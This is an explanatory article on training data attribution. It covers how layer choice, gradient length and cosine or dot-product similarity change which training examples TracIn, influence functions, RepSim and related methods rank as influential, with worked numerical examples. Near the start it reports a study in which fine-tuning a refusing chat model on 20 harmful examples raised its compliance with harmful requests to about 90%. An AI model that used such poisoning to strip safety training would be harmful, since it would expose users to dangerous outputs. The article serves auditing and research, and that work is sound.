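# How layer choice and cosine similarity change which training examples are ranked as influential

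## How training examples are scored and ranked

Training data attribution is the attempt to trace an output of a machine-learning model back to the training examples that shaped it. An attribution method scores every training example by its estimated contribution to one chosen output, then sorts the examples by score. People use these rankings to find harmful or mislabelled data, to look for the source of a false statement, and to pick data for further training. Many of these methods get the score by comparing two lists of numbers computed with the model, one for the training example and one for the output. The ranking depends on which part of the model the numbers come from and on how the analyst compares them.

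Auditors typically use these scores to find the training examples behind a model's bad answer. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) took a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model that refuses dangerous requests and trained it further on a small mixed dataset, which in one version had 230 harmless examples and 20 harmful ones. The model complied with 0.24% of harmful test requests before this training and about 90% after it. Li and colleagues then took one of the bad answers, a step-by-step guide to insider trading, and ran four attribution methods on it that differed only in how they scored the training examples. One method ranked an example about recycling paper first, two ranked a plain-language explanation of linear regression first, and the fourth ranked instructions for stealing someone's identity first.

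The auditor's insider-trading answer is the query: the output whose training sources someone wants to find.

### What there is to compare

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. The loss of an example measures how badly the model predicts it, so the loss is low when the model gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset, often of prompts with answers. The fine-tuning loss is usually an average over the answer tokens alone, and *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) defines it this way.

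Most current language models are transformers. An embedding layer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and a stack of layers then updates these vectors. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position separately. An output head converts the final vectors into next-token probabilities. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state. The Llama 2 model above has 32 layers, and each hidden state has 4,096 numbers.

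An analyst can also compare gradients instead of hidden states. An example's parameter gradient contains one number for every weight, which measures how fast the example's loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The representation gradient measures how the loss would change if a hidden state changed with the weights held fixed, so it is only as long as the hidden state. According to *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the hidden state captures what the input is, and its gradient captures how that state should change to produce the target output. The paper's method, RepT, joins the two into one vector.

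### The formulas

Let a and b be two vectors with p entries each, and let ‖a‖ be the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, set out the three standard scores:

- Dot product: a · b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₚbₚ
- Cosine: cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)
- Euclidean: −‖a − b‖², with the minus sign there so that closer pairs score higher

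For a query vector (1, 0) and two training examples, (3, 4) and (2, 0), the dot products are 3 and 2, so (3, 4) ranks first. The cosine similarities are 0.6 and 1, so (2, 0) ranks first instead. The negative squared Euclidean distances are −20 and −1, which give the same ranking as cosine in this example.

For gradients, the dot product has a derivation behind it. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced TracIn by looking at a single training step. Write z for a training example, z′ for the query, ℓ(w, z) for the loss on z at weights w, and ∇ℓ(w, z) for the parameter gradient. Gradient descent on z moves the weights from w to w − η∇ℓ(w, z), where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. If the step is small, the loss on the query falls by roughly η ∇ℓ(w, z) · ∇ℓ(w, z′). Adding up these drops over every step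 that used z gives its total contribution. Replaying a whole training run is impractical, so the working version uses saved copies of the weights, called checkpoints:

TracIn(z, z′) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇ℓ(wᵢ, z) · ∇ℓ(wᵢ, z′)

Here wᵢ is the set of weights at checkpoint i and ηᵢ is the learning rate in the stretch of training before it. The score is positive if training on z lowered the query's loss and negative if it raised the loss. On a small digit-recognition network, the changes in loss predicted by the single-step approximation had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual changes. Using a handful of checkpoints is a cruder approximation, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists it as a possible source of error. The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent. Other optimisers, such as Adam, compute the step differently, so the formula should change accordingly.

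Influence functions start from retraining instead: what would happen to the query if the example had counted for slightly more, or had been absent? Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, go through the steps. Add a tiny extra weight ε to the training example's loss and let the model settle at its new minimum. The weights shift by about −εH⁻¹g, where g is the example's parameter gradient and H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the average training loss for every pair of weights. Carry that shift through to the query, whose gradient is g′, and its loss changes by −ε gᵀH⁻¹g′. Removing one example out of n is the case ε = −1/n. The score is therefore, up to a constant,

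I(z, z′) = gᵀ H⁻¹ g′

where ᵀ lays the column g on its side so that the product is a single number. Without H⁻¹ this is the gradient dot product again. With it, directions in which the training loss is nearly flat count for more, and steep directions count for less. Both TracIn and the influence function have normalised variants.

The sign of an influence score depends on the paper's convention, and an auditor who confuses the conventions will mistake helpful examples for harmful ones. Zhu and Cangelosi keep the minus sign in their definition, so a helpful example scores negative. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) drops it, so a helpful example scores positive. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) points out that examples can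 also be sorted by the absolute size of their scores. This puts the most helpful and most harmful examples together at the top.

The derivation assumes a model trained to a minimum, which large networks rarely reach. When they don't, H may have no inverse, so researchers substitute an approximation of H that never has negative curvature and add a small constant to its diagonal. The resulting scores no longer predict the effect of retraining. The linguistic study *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) interprets its scores more modestly, as a measure of how strongly the trained model responds to giving a sentence more weight.

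RepSim is much simpler. It takes the hidden state of the last token at the last layer, for the training example and for the query, and scores their similarity:

RepSim(z, z′) = sim(h(z), h(z′))

Li and colleagues chose that position because it gathers the information the model uses to predict the next word. This method returned the identity-theft example. The "sim" in the name can refer to different similarity measures. Schoenegger and Roth use a dot product, while Hanawa and colleagues tried all three similarity measures on last-layer states. The formula doesn't include a loss or a weight update. RepSim assumes that the influential examples are those close to the query in the model's internal space.

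### The analyst's choices

Anyone who runs one of these methods has to settle several things, often by accepting a default.

| Choice | Common options |
|---|---|
| Vector | hidden state, parameter gradient, representation gradient, or two of them joined |
| Layers | embedding layer, a middle layer, last layer, output head, all layers |
| Weights within a layer (parameter gradients only) | attention, MLP, or both |
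| Tokens | last prompt token, first answer token, average over all tokens |
| Normalisation | none, unit length, adjustment for the optimiser |
| Similarity | dot product, cosine, Euclidean, curvature-corrected product |
| Combination over layers | sum or average of scores, sum of ranks, votes |

A 32-layer model allows 256 single-layer rankings of the same data, because each layer can be scored with two kinds of vector (hidden state or representation gradient), two ways of handling tokens and two similarity measures. With TracIn, the ranking also depends on the checkpoint. When Garima and colleagues searched an image dataset for mislabelled pictures, the top tenth of the ranking held more deer and frogs at an early checkpoint and more trucks at a later one.

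The way scores from different layers are combined can change the ranking. A dot product is a sum over coordinates, so the score from a full gradient is the sum of the scores from each layer. In *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, Vitel and Chhabra (2025) argue that when scores are added or averaged across layers, those of opposite sign cancel and a layer with large scores dominates the total. They propose two replacements. One ranks the training examples separately at each layer and adds up the ranks. The other, designed for finding bad data, is a vote in which the lowest-ranked example at each layer gets k votes, the next gets k − 1, and so on down to zero.

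The main reason not to use every layer is size. Heo and colleagues estimate that a single parameter gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes in half precision, so storing one for each of 5,000 fine-tuning examples would take 80 terabytes. The Hessian is far larger because it has one entry for every pair of weights, about 64 billion billion for that model, and the computation needed to invert it grows with the cube of the number of weights.

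LoRA (low-rank adaptation) can shrink the gradient that TracIn has to store for each example. This form of fine-tuning leaves the original weights fixed and trains small extra matrices beside some of them. In the RepT experiments, Li and colleagues attached these to two of the weight matrices inside each attention block, which reduced the stored gradient per example for a 7-billion-parameter model from 25.1 gigabytes to 8 megabytes. The smaller gradient covers only the added matrices, so it has no entries for the MLPs, the embedding layer or the output head.

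Other groups have restricted the calculation to other parts of the model. Garima and colleagues used only the last layer in several of their tests. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, scaled to models of 52 billion parameters by considering only the MLP weights, and even then could search just a fraction of the training text. *Concept Influence* (2026) instead kept the attention weights, which performed about as well as the MLPs and took much less memory. *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (2026) works at the output head, where gradients are largest. Vitel and Chhabra find little consensus on which layers are best, which seems accurate.

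The effect of using fewer layers depends on the data. In *Concept Influence*, scores computed from only every fifth or sixth layer correlated above 0.9 with scores from all layers in almost all settings, but the correlation fell to between 0.6 and 0.7 on a medical dataset and a set of school mathematics problems. Even a correlation above 0.9 does not show whether the ten examples an auditor would read stayed the same.

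### Measuring agreement between rankings

Spearman correlation compares two complete rankings. If d is the difference between an example's two positions and there are n examples without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

It runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones, with values near 0 for unrelated ones.

Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-ranked examples that two rankings have in common. If the top-10 lists from two layers share five examples, the overlap is 5/10. Some researchers prefer the Jaccard version, which divides by the number of distinct examples across both lists and here gives 5/15, or 0.33. A reader has to check which version a paper reports.

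Two rankings can agree almost perfectly overall but share none of their top examples. For example, if the top ten of 1,000 training examples swap places with the next ten, the Spearman correlation between the old and new rankings is still above 0.9999, but the top-10 overlap is zero. Schoenegger and Roth therefore report Spearman alongside rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to agreement near the top.

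Unlike the other measures, precision at k needs a known answer. It is the fraction of the k highest-ranked examples that belong to a set the experimenter has marked as correct, such as planted harmful examples. If eight of the top ten are planted, precision at 10 is 0.8. This score is hard to interpret without the base rate. If 250 of 5,000 examples are harmful, a random ordering scores 0.05 on average.

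### Stable, similar or causal

A ranking needs separate tests for whether it is stable, whether it finds examples similar to the query, and whether it finds the examples that changed the model. A good result on one test does not imply a good result on the others.

Stability is the easiest property to check, since it requires only a second ranking from another layer, checkpoint or similarity measure. But it is weak evidence that a ranking is good in other ways. For example, a search-engine formula that counts shared words gives the same ranking whichever layer is chosen, because it doesn't use the model. Some instability may also reflect real differences in influence. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) notes that an example's true influence can change with the random seed of the training run.

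When people read the top of a ranked list, they notice similarity and find it persuasive. Hanawa and colleagues distinguish plausible explanations, which convince a user, from faithful ones, which reflect how the model reached its output. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026), a study of image generators, shows the difference. For a generated picture of skateboarding, every method retrieved skateboarding scenes, including general image encoders that compare pictures by appearance and use nothing from the generator. But these encoders did relatively poorly in a test that removed the selected images and measured the effect.

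The direct way to test whether a training example changed the model is to retrain without it. This usually takes too much compute for even one example, let alone all of them. Even approximate versions need hundreds of retrainings, according to *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attribution methods. Deletion can also miss influential text. If the data contain two copies of a text, removing one may change nothing even though the pair mattered. Garima and colleagues raise this objection against influence functions.

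In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) retrained small GPT-2-type models on controlled splits of the data and found that high-scoring examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the grammatical pattern or fact in question. The recycling example at the top of the auditor's list may therefore look absurd without being wrong. A better reason to distrust it is that when Li and colleagues fine-tuned the same Llama model on harmless examples alone, it complied with only 0.48% of harmful requests, so the harmful examples, at least as a group, made the model comply more often.

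## How gradient length, cosine and layer enter the score

Three training examples and a model with two tiny layers are enough to show how far the analyst's choices can move a ranking. Suppose each layer has two weights, so that every gradient has four entries, and let a bar separate layer A from layer B. The query's gradient is (1, 0 | 1, 0). The training examples have these gradients:

- p = (3, 4 | 2, 0)
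- q = (1, 0 | −1, 2)
- r = (10, 2 | 0, 1)

| Score | p | q | r | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A, dot product | 3 | 1 | 10 | r, p, q |
| Layer A, cosine | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.98 | q, r, p |
| Layer B, dot product | 2 | −1 | 0 | p, r, q |
| Layer B, cosine | 1.00 | −0.45 | 0 | p, r, q |
| Both layers, dot product | 5 | 0 | 10 | r, p, q |
| Both layers joined, cosine | 0.66 | 0 | 0.69 | r, p, q |
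| Mean of the two layer cosines | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.49 | p, r, q |

Each example ranks first somewhere in the table. In layer A, q points in exactly the query's direction, so the cosine ranks it first. It is also by far the shortest of the three vectors, so the dot product ranks it last. In layer B, only p has a positive score, so both measures rank it first. When both layers are used, the top-ranked example depends on whether the analyst joins the vectors before taking the cosine or averages the two layers' cosines.

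Hanawa and colleagues show that when training examples are ranked by dot product, even one perfectly aligned with the query ranks below a rival if its gradient's length is smaller than the rival's length times the rival's cosine with the query. In layer A, q has length 1, so a gradient of length 100 would outrank q with a cosine of only 0.02, meaning it is almost perpendicular to the query. Hanawa and colleagues found this effect in a small image classifier, where the gradient dot product and the influence function ranked only the few training images with very long gradients as the most relevant.

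### Adding layers and joining them

Two identities explain the lower rows of the table. Let a be the query's gradient and b a training example's, and let aₖ and bₖ be the parts that belong to layer k. The first is the layer-by-layer sum of dot products:

a · b = Σₖ aₖ · bₖ

For p this is 3 + 2 = 5. For q it is 1 − 1 = 0, which is the cancellation between layers that Vitel and Chhabra object to.

For the second identity, replace each aₖ · bₖ by ‖aₖ‖ ‖bₖ‖ cos(aₖ, bₖ) and divide by the two full lengths:

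cos(a, b) = Σₖ vₖ cos(aₖ, bₖ), with vₖ = ‖aₖ‖ ‖bₖ‖ / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The joint cosine is a weighted sum of the layer cosines, and layers with longer gradients get larger weights. For r, the weights are 0.70 on layer A and 0.07 on layer B, so layer B hardly counts. For q, they are 0.29 and 0.65. A cosine over the whole gradient therefore removes differences in gradient length between training examples but keeps those between layers within each example.

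The weights add up to at most 1, and they reach 1 only if both gradients divide their length among the layers in the same proportions. The weights for r add up to 0.77 because nearly all of its length is in layer A, while the query's is evenly split, so r can score at most 0.77. If the analyst first scales each layer's part to length one, every weight becomes 1/L for a model with L layers. The joint cosine is then the mean of the layer cosines, and ranking by that mean puts p first.

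Real networks can be more lopsided than this example. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) describes a small image classifier whose first and last layers held 0.04% of the weights but accounted for more than half of the gradient's length for the inputs studied. The paper estimates that a weight in those two layers counted, on average, over 2,000 times as much as a weight elsewhere. A "full-gradient" cosine on such a network therefore mostly compares those two layers. A layer with long gradients also may not have learned much, because the gradients of different examples can cancel and leave its weights almost unchanged.

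*Select or Project?* (Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) uses these identities to compute the cosine for any subset of the 113 weight matrices in a 1.2-billion-parameter language model. For each pair of examples compared, it stores one dot product per matrix, together with each gradient's dot product with itself, and then calculates the cosines without using the gradients again. It searches for good subsets by adding one matrix at a time, and tests them on picking out the original of a reworded training example from five candidates.

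When another model had reworded both prompt and answer, the full gradient already succeeded 99.3% of the time. When the model under study wrote its own answer to a reworded prompt, the full gradient's success rate fell to 21.8%, barely above the 20% chance level, and the best small subset of layers reached about 36%. The search for that subset maximised the same accuracy that the paper reports, so part of the gain may come from fitting the subset to the test. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that more layers always give a better ranking.

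A curvature-corrected score doesn't automatically split by layer. The matrix H⁻¹ generally has entries that link weights in different layers, so the score includes terms that pair the query's gradient in one layer with the training example's gradient in another. Grosse and colleagues get a clean split by assuming these links away. They replace H with an approximation G that treats gradients in different layers as uncorrelated, which leaves one separate block Gₖ per layer. With g for the training example's gradient, g′ for the query's, and a small constant λ on the diagonal (called damping), the score becomes

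I(z, z′) ≈ Σₖ g′ₖᵀ (Gₖ + λI)⁻¹ gₖ

where I on the right is the identity matrix. They adopted the approximation because it makes G cheap to invert, and the layer split came as a bonus. In their language models the total was spread about evenly over the layers on average. The layers did favour different training texts, though. The lowest and highest layers favoured texts that shared wording with the query, and the middle layers favoured texts related to it more abstractly. The sum hides this difference.

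### The link between gradients and hidden states

An exact formula relates gradient scores to hidden-state scores at the output head. Hanawa and colleagues derive it for a linear classifier, and it applies here because a network's output head is a linear classifier whose input is the last hidden state.

Let h be that hidden state and W the weights of the head. The model multiplies them and turns the result into a vector π of probabilities, one for each possible token. Let y be the vector with a 1 at the correct token and 0 elsewhere. The difference e = π − y is the residual, the model's error on this prediction. Differentiating the loss with respect to W gives a table of numbers whose entry in row c and column j is eⱼ with j replaced by the token c, times the j-th entry of the hidden state:

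∇W ℓ = e hᵀ

Multiply two such tables entry by entry and add everything up, and the sum factorises:

(e hᵀ) · (e′ h′ᵀ) = (e · e′)(h · h′)

The length of the gradient is ‖e‖ ‖h‖ by the same argument. Dividing gives

cos(gradients) = cos(e, e′) × cos(h, h′)

So RepSim with a cosine is the output-head gradient score with the residual factor left out.

The residual can reverse the sign of a score. Suppose there are only three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 after some context. In a training example, the first token comes next, so the residual is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). In a query with the same context, the third token comes next, so the residual is (0.7, 0.2, −0.9). The hidden states are identical, so RepSim gives the pair the maximum score of 1. The residuals have a cosine of −0.60, and so do the gradients. The negative sign makes sense because training on the first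 token makes the third less likely.

When two predictions have the same correct token, the cosine between their residuals is never negative, because both residuals are negative or zero at that token and positive or zero everywhere else. With different correct tokens and a vocabulary of many thousands, the residuals are often nearly perpendicular, so the output-head score is close to zero however similar the contexts are.

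The formula holds for one prediction at a time. An answer with several tokens has a gradient that is a sum of such tables, and the dot product of two answers then pairs every token of one with every token of the other:

Σₛ Σₜ (eₛ · e′ₜ)(hₛ · h′ₜ)

Deeper in the network, Grosse and colleagues use the same kind of product for the MLP weights. At a single token, the gradient of a weight matrix is the outer product of the vector entering it and the gradient of the loss with respect to the vector leaving it. The cosine between two one-token gradients is therefore the cosine between the input vectors times the cosine between the backward gradients, which take the place of the residuals. This split generally fails when an example's gradient is summed over several tokens. RepT concatenates a hidden state and a representation gradient, so it adds the two similarities instead of multiplying them, and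 an example can score well when only one half matches. How much each half counts depends on its length, unless the analyst rescales the halves first.

### What makes a gradient long

In the output-head formula, a larger residual makes the gradient longer. In the three-token example, the likely continuation has a loss of 0.36 and a residual of length 0.37, while the unlikely one has a loss of 2.30 and a residual of length 1.16. Hammoudeh and Lowd prove that for models with a single output and common losses, including the logistic loss, a lower loss always means a smaller derivative at the output. With the logistic loss, the derivative has size 1 − e^(−loss), where e is here the base of natural logarithms, so for well-fitted examples it almost equals the loss. With more than two classes, the ordering usually holds but has exceptions.

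Influence methods tend to underrate training examples with small losses, which Hammoudeh and Lowd call a low-loss penalty. They demonstrated it by adding 150 handwritten zeros labelled "airplane" to 10,000 pictures of frogs and airplanes. Networks that had never seen the zeros classified them close to randomly, while networks trained with them called every test zero an airplane, so the 150 zeros were plainly responsible. Yet none of the standard methods reliably ranked zeros among the five most influential training examples for a test zero, and influence functions returned frogs. The zeros had made one another so easy to learn that their losses were usually several orders of magnitude below those of the ordinary pictures, which made each zero look unimportant.

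Instead of this penalty, outliers and mislabelled examples get a bonus, because the model fits them badly. In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) looked up the most helpful training image for each of 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. Plain influence functions returned only 2,704 different images, so the same digits kept reappearing as the explanation for unrelated predictions. The model fitted these images badly, giving their labels an average probability of 0.17. In a second model, which guesses the language of a surname, the top examples for the Russian name Vasyukov were Russian names that the model mistook for Japanese, such as Tokovoi and Nasikan.

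For text, gradient length also depends on the number of tokens and on whether the loss sums or averages over them. Suppose an answer has T tokens whose gradients all have length c and point in unrelated directions. Their sum has length c√T, and their average has length c/√T. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, average over the answer's tokens, which gives short answers longer gradients. Under these assumptions, a 4-token answer has a gradient five times as long as a 100-token answer. They found that dot products then heavily favoured short examples and selected worse training data. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, sum over tokens, and their dot products returned long, irrelevant passages. Before comparing dot-product rankings from two papers, it helps to check whether each one sums or averages.

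### Ways to remove length

Barshan and colleagues start from a constraint. Suppose an analyst may change the weight of any one training example, but only by so much that the model's weights move a distance of at most δ. Which example could change the query's loss most? Changing the example's weight by ε moves the model's weights by −εH⁻¹g, so the largest permitted ε is δ/‖H⁻¹g‖. The query's loss changes by ε times the influence score. The best example is the one with the largest

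|I(z, z′)| / ‖H⁻¹g‖

This measure, called θ-relative influence, ranks examples for a given query by the cosine between the query's gradient and the weight change H⁻¹g that each example would cause (with the sign dropped).

Their second version limits the change in the model's predictions instead. The analyst may now change the loss by only a small amount on average, in squared terms, over outputs drawn from the model itself. This uses the Fisher information matrix F, the average of gᵀ's products with g over such outputs, in place of the Hessian. The average squared change works out as ε² gᵀF⁻¹g, and the score becomes

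I(z, z′) / √I(z, z)

ℓ-relative influence divides an example's influence by the square root of its influence on itself. It is also a cosine, taken after multiplying both gradients by F^(−1/2). On the digits, the two versions of relative influence returned more than 8,500 different images for the 10,000 queries, with average probabilities of about 0.93. For the name Vasyukov, relative influence returned Gasyukov, Tsayukov and other names ending in "kov".

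Hammoudeh and Lowd make a simpler change by rescaling each gradient to length one. In an influence function, they divide by ‖g‖ before the curvature correction, so the corrected vector can still be long. In TracIn, the rescaled score is a sum of cosines over checkpoints, weighted by the learning rate. They call this GAS (gradient aggregated similarity). At a single checkpoint, the length of the query's gradient can't affect the ranking, because it scales every score equally. Over several checkpoints, it changes how much each checkpoint contributes to the total. The query's gradient tends to be longest early in training, or when the model still predicts something else for the query, and without rescaling those checkpoints dominate. Another version, GAS-L, rescales each layer separately, which fixes the two-layer dominance described above. On the dataset of frogs, airplanes and zeros, all the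 rescaled methods put zeros in the top five, and GAS did best.

LESS applies the cosine to something other than the training example's gradient. Language models usually train with Adam, an optimiser that keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares. Its step is the first average divided, entry by entry, by the square root of the second. Xia and colleagues compute the step Γ(z) that Adam would take on each training example, and score

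Σᵢ ηᵢ cos(∇ℓ(wᵢ, z′), Γ(wᵢ, z))

The running averages come from a short warm-up run on a random 5% of the data. To save space, LESS uses LoRA gradients and compresses each one to 8,192 entries with a random projection, which multiplies the gradient by a random matrix and roughly preserves dot products.

This cosine doesn't completely remove the effect of gradient length. Adam's step mixes the new gradient with an average of past ones, which is the same for every candidate. The longer the new gradient, the more it can pull the step towards its own direction. Two examples whose gradients point the same way but differ in length can therefore get different LESS scores. An answer's format can also affect its gradient's direction, which rescaling doesn't change.

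TrackStar, the method of Chang and colleagues, has the most steps. It divides each gradient entry by its typical size during training, compresses the result to 65,536 entries, multiplies by R^(−1/2), and scales to length one. The score is the dot product of two such vectors. R is a curvature estimate, and its unusual feature is that it mixes two sources:

R = λ R_queries + (1 − λ) R_training

The queries in a task often share a template, such as "is located in the following country". The template adds a large common component to every query's gradient, so training texts that resemble only the template score well. Scaling the gradients to unit length doesn't fix this. For example, the gradients (10, 1) and (10, −1), where the first entry is the template and the second is the fact, have a cosine of 0.98 although the facts point in opposite directions. Shrinking the first entry tenfold lowers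 the cosine to 0. Multiplying by R^(−1/2) similarly shrinks the directions that the queries share. Chang and colleagues set the mixture, with λ at 0.90 or 0.99 depending on the corpus, so that it shrinks roughly the thousand strongest shared directions.

| Method | What it scales to a common length |
|---|---|
| θ-relative influence | the weight change H⁻¹g |
| ℓ-relative influence | the gradient after multiplication by F^(−1/2) |
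| Renormalised influence function | the raw gradient, before curvature correction |
| GAS | the raw gradients at each checkpoint |
| GAS-L | each layer's part of those gradients |
| LESS | the query's gradient and the training example's Adam step |
| TrackStar | the gradient after both corrections and compression |

All seven appear in the literature as "normalised" or "cosine" scores, but they can rank the same examples differently.

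### The case for keeping length

In a plain gradient step, doubling an example's gradient doubles the distance the weights move and, to first order, the change in the query's loss. Dividing that change by the gradient's length, ‖g‖, gives the change in loss per unit of distance moved. Because examples move the weights different distances, this isn't the right quantity for comparing their influence.

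The same thing happens with outliers in least-squares regression. Hammoudeh and Lowd note in their survey that one bad point can shift the fitted line by any amount, so its influence on the predictions has no upper limit. A method that ranks this point low because it is unusual misses the main cause of the bad fit. Someone looking for labelling errors would want the point ranked at the top.

Cosine is also unreliable for examples with very short gradients. If the model already fits an example almost perfectly, the example's gradient is close to zero, and small numerical errors can determine its direction. A gradient of (0.001, 0) has a cosine of 1 with a query gradient of (1, 0), although a training step on that example would barely change the model. Using several checkpoints reduces this problem, since the example may have had a substantial gradient earlier in training.

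To test this, Barshan and colleagues removed the training image that each method ranked most helpful for each of 100 test digits, retraining the model after each removal. The test digit's loss changed by 0.0106 on average with plain influence, 0.0084 and 0.0086 with the two relative versions, and 0.0048 with the nearest neighbour in pixel space. The images chosen by plain influence had the largest effect, as the theory predicts, but the standard errors are around 0.0025, so its lead over relative influence is small and uncertain. The side effects differed much more clearly. Removing the images chosen by plain influence moved the model's weights about ten times as far as removing those chosen by relative influence, and changed the losses on the training set by more than ten times as much.

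Two other experiments favour discarding gradient length even when the test measures an effect on the model. Hammoudeh and Lowd removed the top-ranked fraction of an ordinary image dataset, retrained, and counted how often the new models misclassified the query. The rescaled rankings did at least as well as the originals at every fraction they tried. The penalty on low-loss examples matters here because the test removes a whole group at once, and similar examples can each have a short gradient but still be decisive together.

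Chang and colleagues used a tail-patch test, which takes one more training step on a retrieved text and measures how much more likely the query's answer becomes. They searched all 365 million passages that an 8-billion-parameter model had trained on. Texts ranked by dot product raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.04% on average. Ranking by cosine instead raised the gain to 1.95%, and TrackStar reached 2.11%. They call this surprising, since the test doesn't limit how much else a text may change in the model and so should favor long gradients. They argue that the long gradients in such a large corpus are mostly noise, so rescaling makes the influence estimate itself more accurate.

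The first-order argument for including gradient length is sound, but it assumes that the dot product is accurate. Among hundreds of millions of candidates, the examples with the highest dot products are those with extremely long gradients, and a small error in the angle can put an irrelevant example among them. Cosine therefore seems the better default for searching a large corpus. For a small dataset that may contain bad labels, an auditor can, with little extra work, compute both scores and read the examples where the rankings differ.

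### Changing the coordinates of the weights

Part of a gradient's length depends only on the units of the weights. Suppose we rewrite each weight in layer B of the two-layer model as ten times a new variable. The model computes the same function, but its gradients in layer B are ten times as long. The query becomes (1, 0 | 10, 0) and p becomes (3, 4 | 20, 0). The joint dot products for p, q and r change from 5, 0 and 10 to 203, −99 and 10, and the joint cosines change from 0.66, 0 and 0.69 to 0.98, −0.44 and 0.07. Both rankings change from r, p, q to p, r, q. The mean of the layer cosines stays the same because it ignores the length of each layer's part, but a change that mixed the weights within a layer would change the mean too.

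An exact curvature correction is immune to all such changes. Write the old weights as w = Au, where u holds the new variables and A is any invertible matrix. By the chain rule, a gradient g becomes Aᵀg and the Hessian H becomes AᵀHA. The corrected score in the new variables is

(Aᵀg)ᵀ (AᵀHA)⁻¹ (Aᵀg′) = gᵀA A⁻¹H⁻¹(Aᵀ)⁻¹ Aᵀg′ = gᵀH⁻¹g′

A cancels out of the corrected score, so that score doesn't change. The plain dot product becomes gᵀAAᵀg′, which equals the old one for all gradients only if A is a rotation or reflection. Among the normalised scores, ℓ-relative influence also stays the same, because it combines corrected scores. The θ-relative version and the renormalised influence function can change, because each divides by an ordinary length.

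Damping breaks the cancellation because, with λ added to the diagonal, the score in the new variables equals gᵀ(H + λ(AAᵀ)⁻¹)⁻¹g′ in the old ones, which depends on the choice of units. For example, if H is the identity matrix in the original two-layer model and λ = 10, r scores 0.91 and p scores 0.45 before the change of units. Afterwards r still scores 0.91, but p scores 2.09 and ranks first. Grosse and colleagues need damping because a large network has many directions with almost no curvature, so their scores are only partly protected from changes of units, while scores from the exact formula are fully protected.

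Dependence on the units is less of a defect for TracIn, because TracIn describes the steps that gradient descent took. Those steps would have been different in the new variables, so TracIn's dot product should change too, provided the analyst computes it in the variables used for training. The influence function, by contrast, should not depend on the units, because it describes where the minimum moves, and the minimum is the same model in any units.

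## What cosine similarity of hidden states measures

Unlike the gradient scores, RepSim is not derived from the training process. The cosine between two hidden states depends on what the two texts have in common, but also on the layer and token the states are taken from and on whatever all the model's hidden states share.

### How a state changes with depth

Each transformer layer adds an update to the hidden state instead of replacing it. Suppose two texts both have the state (1, 0) at some layer, so their cosine is 1. The next layer adds (0, 3) to one and (0, −3) to the other, and the cosine falls to −0.8. If a later layer adds (9, 0) to both, the states become (10, 3) and (10, −3), and the cosine rises to 0.83 even though the difference between the states is still (0, 6).

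At the embedding layer, the last token's vector depends only on that token and, in some models, its position. Two different prompts that end in a question mark can therefore have identical last-token vectors at this layer. In later layers, attention adds information from the earlier tokens. *OrthoRank* (2025) reports that in Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, a token's hidden states are similar at adjacent layers but have low cosine similarity when they are many layers apart. Rankings should therefore tend to be similar between neighbouring layers, but may differ between distant ones.

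*TokDrift* (2025) compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's hidden states for the same code before and after small rewrites that changed how the code splits into tokens. The states were most similar in the middle layers and less so at the last. This fits Grosse and colleagues' finding that the middle layers give more weight to abstractly related texts. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) leaves the last layer out of most of its plots because a final normalisation step drastically alters the states there. Schulte and Rügamer also find that state vectors get longer with depth, so a dot product summed over layers would give the later layers more weight.

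### Last token or mean over tokens

In most current language models, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's state can reflect the whole text. RepSim usually uses this state. But the model also uses it to predict the next word, so two unrelated documents that are cut off after "on the" may have similar last-token states. The mean of all the tokens' states depends less on where the text stops.

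The first token causes a worse problem for the mean. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, averaged over all tokens and got a cosine of about 1.000 for almost any pair of words, even random ones. Leaving out the first position fixed this. In many models, the hidden state of one early token has a few enormous entries, known as massive activations. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) shows that in Qwen3-4B, once these appear, the token's hidden state keeps nearly the same length and direction through the middle layers, whatever the input.

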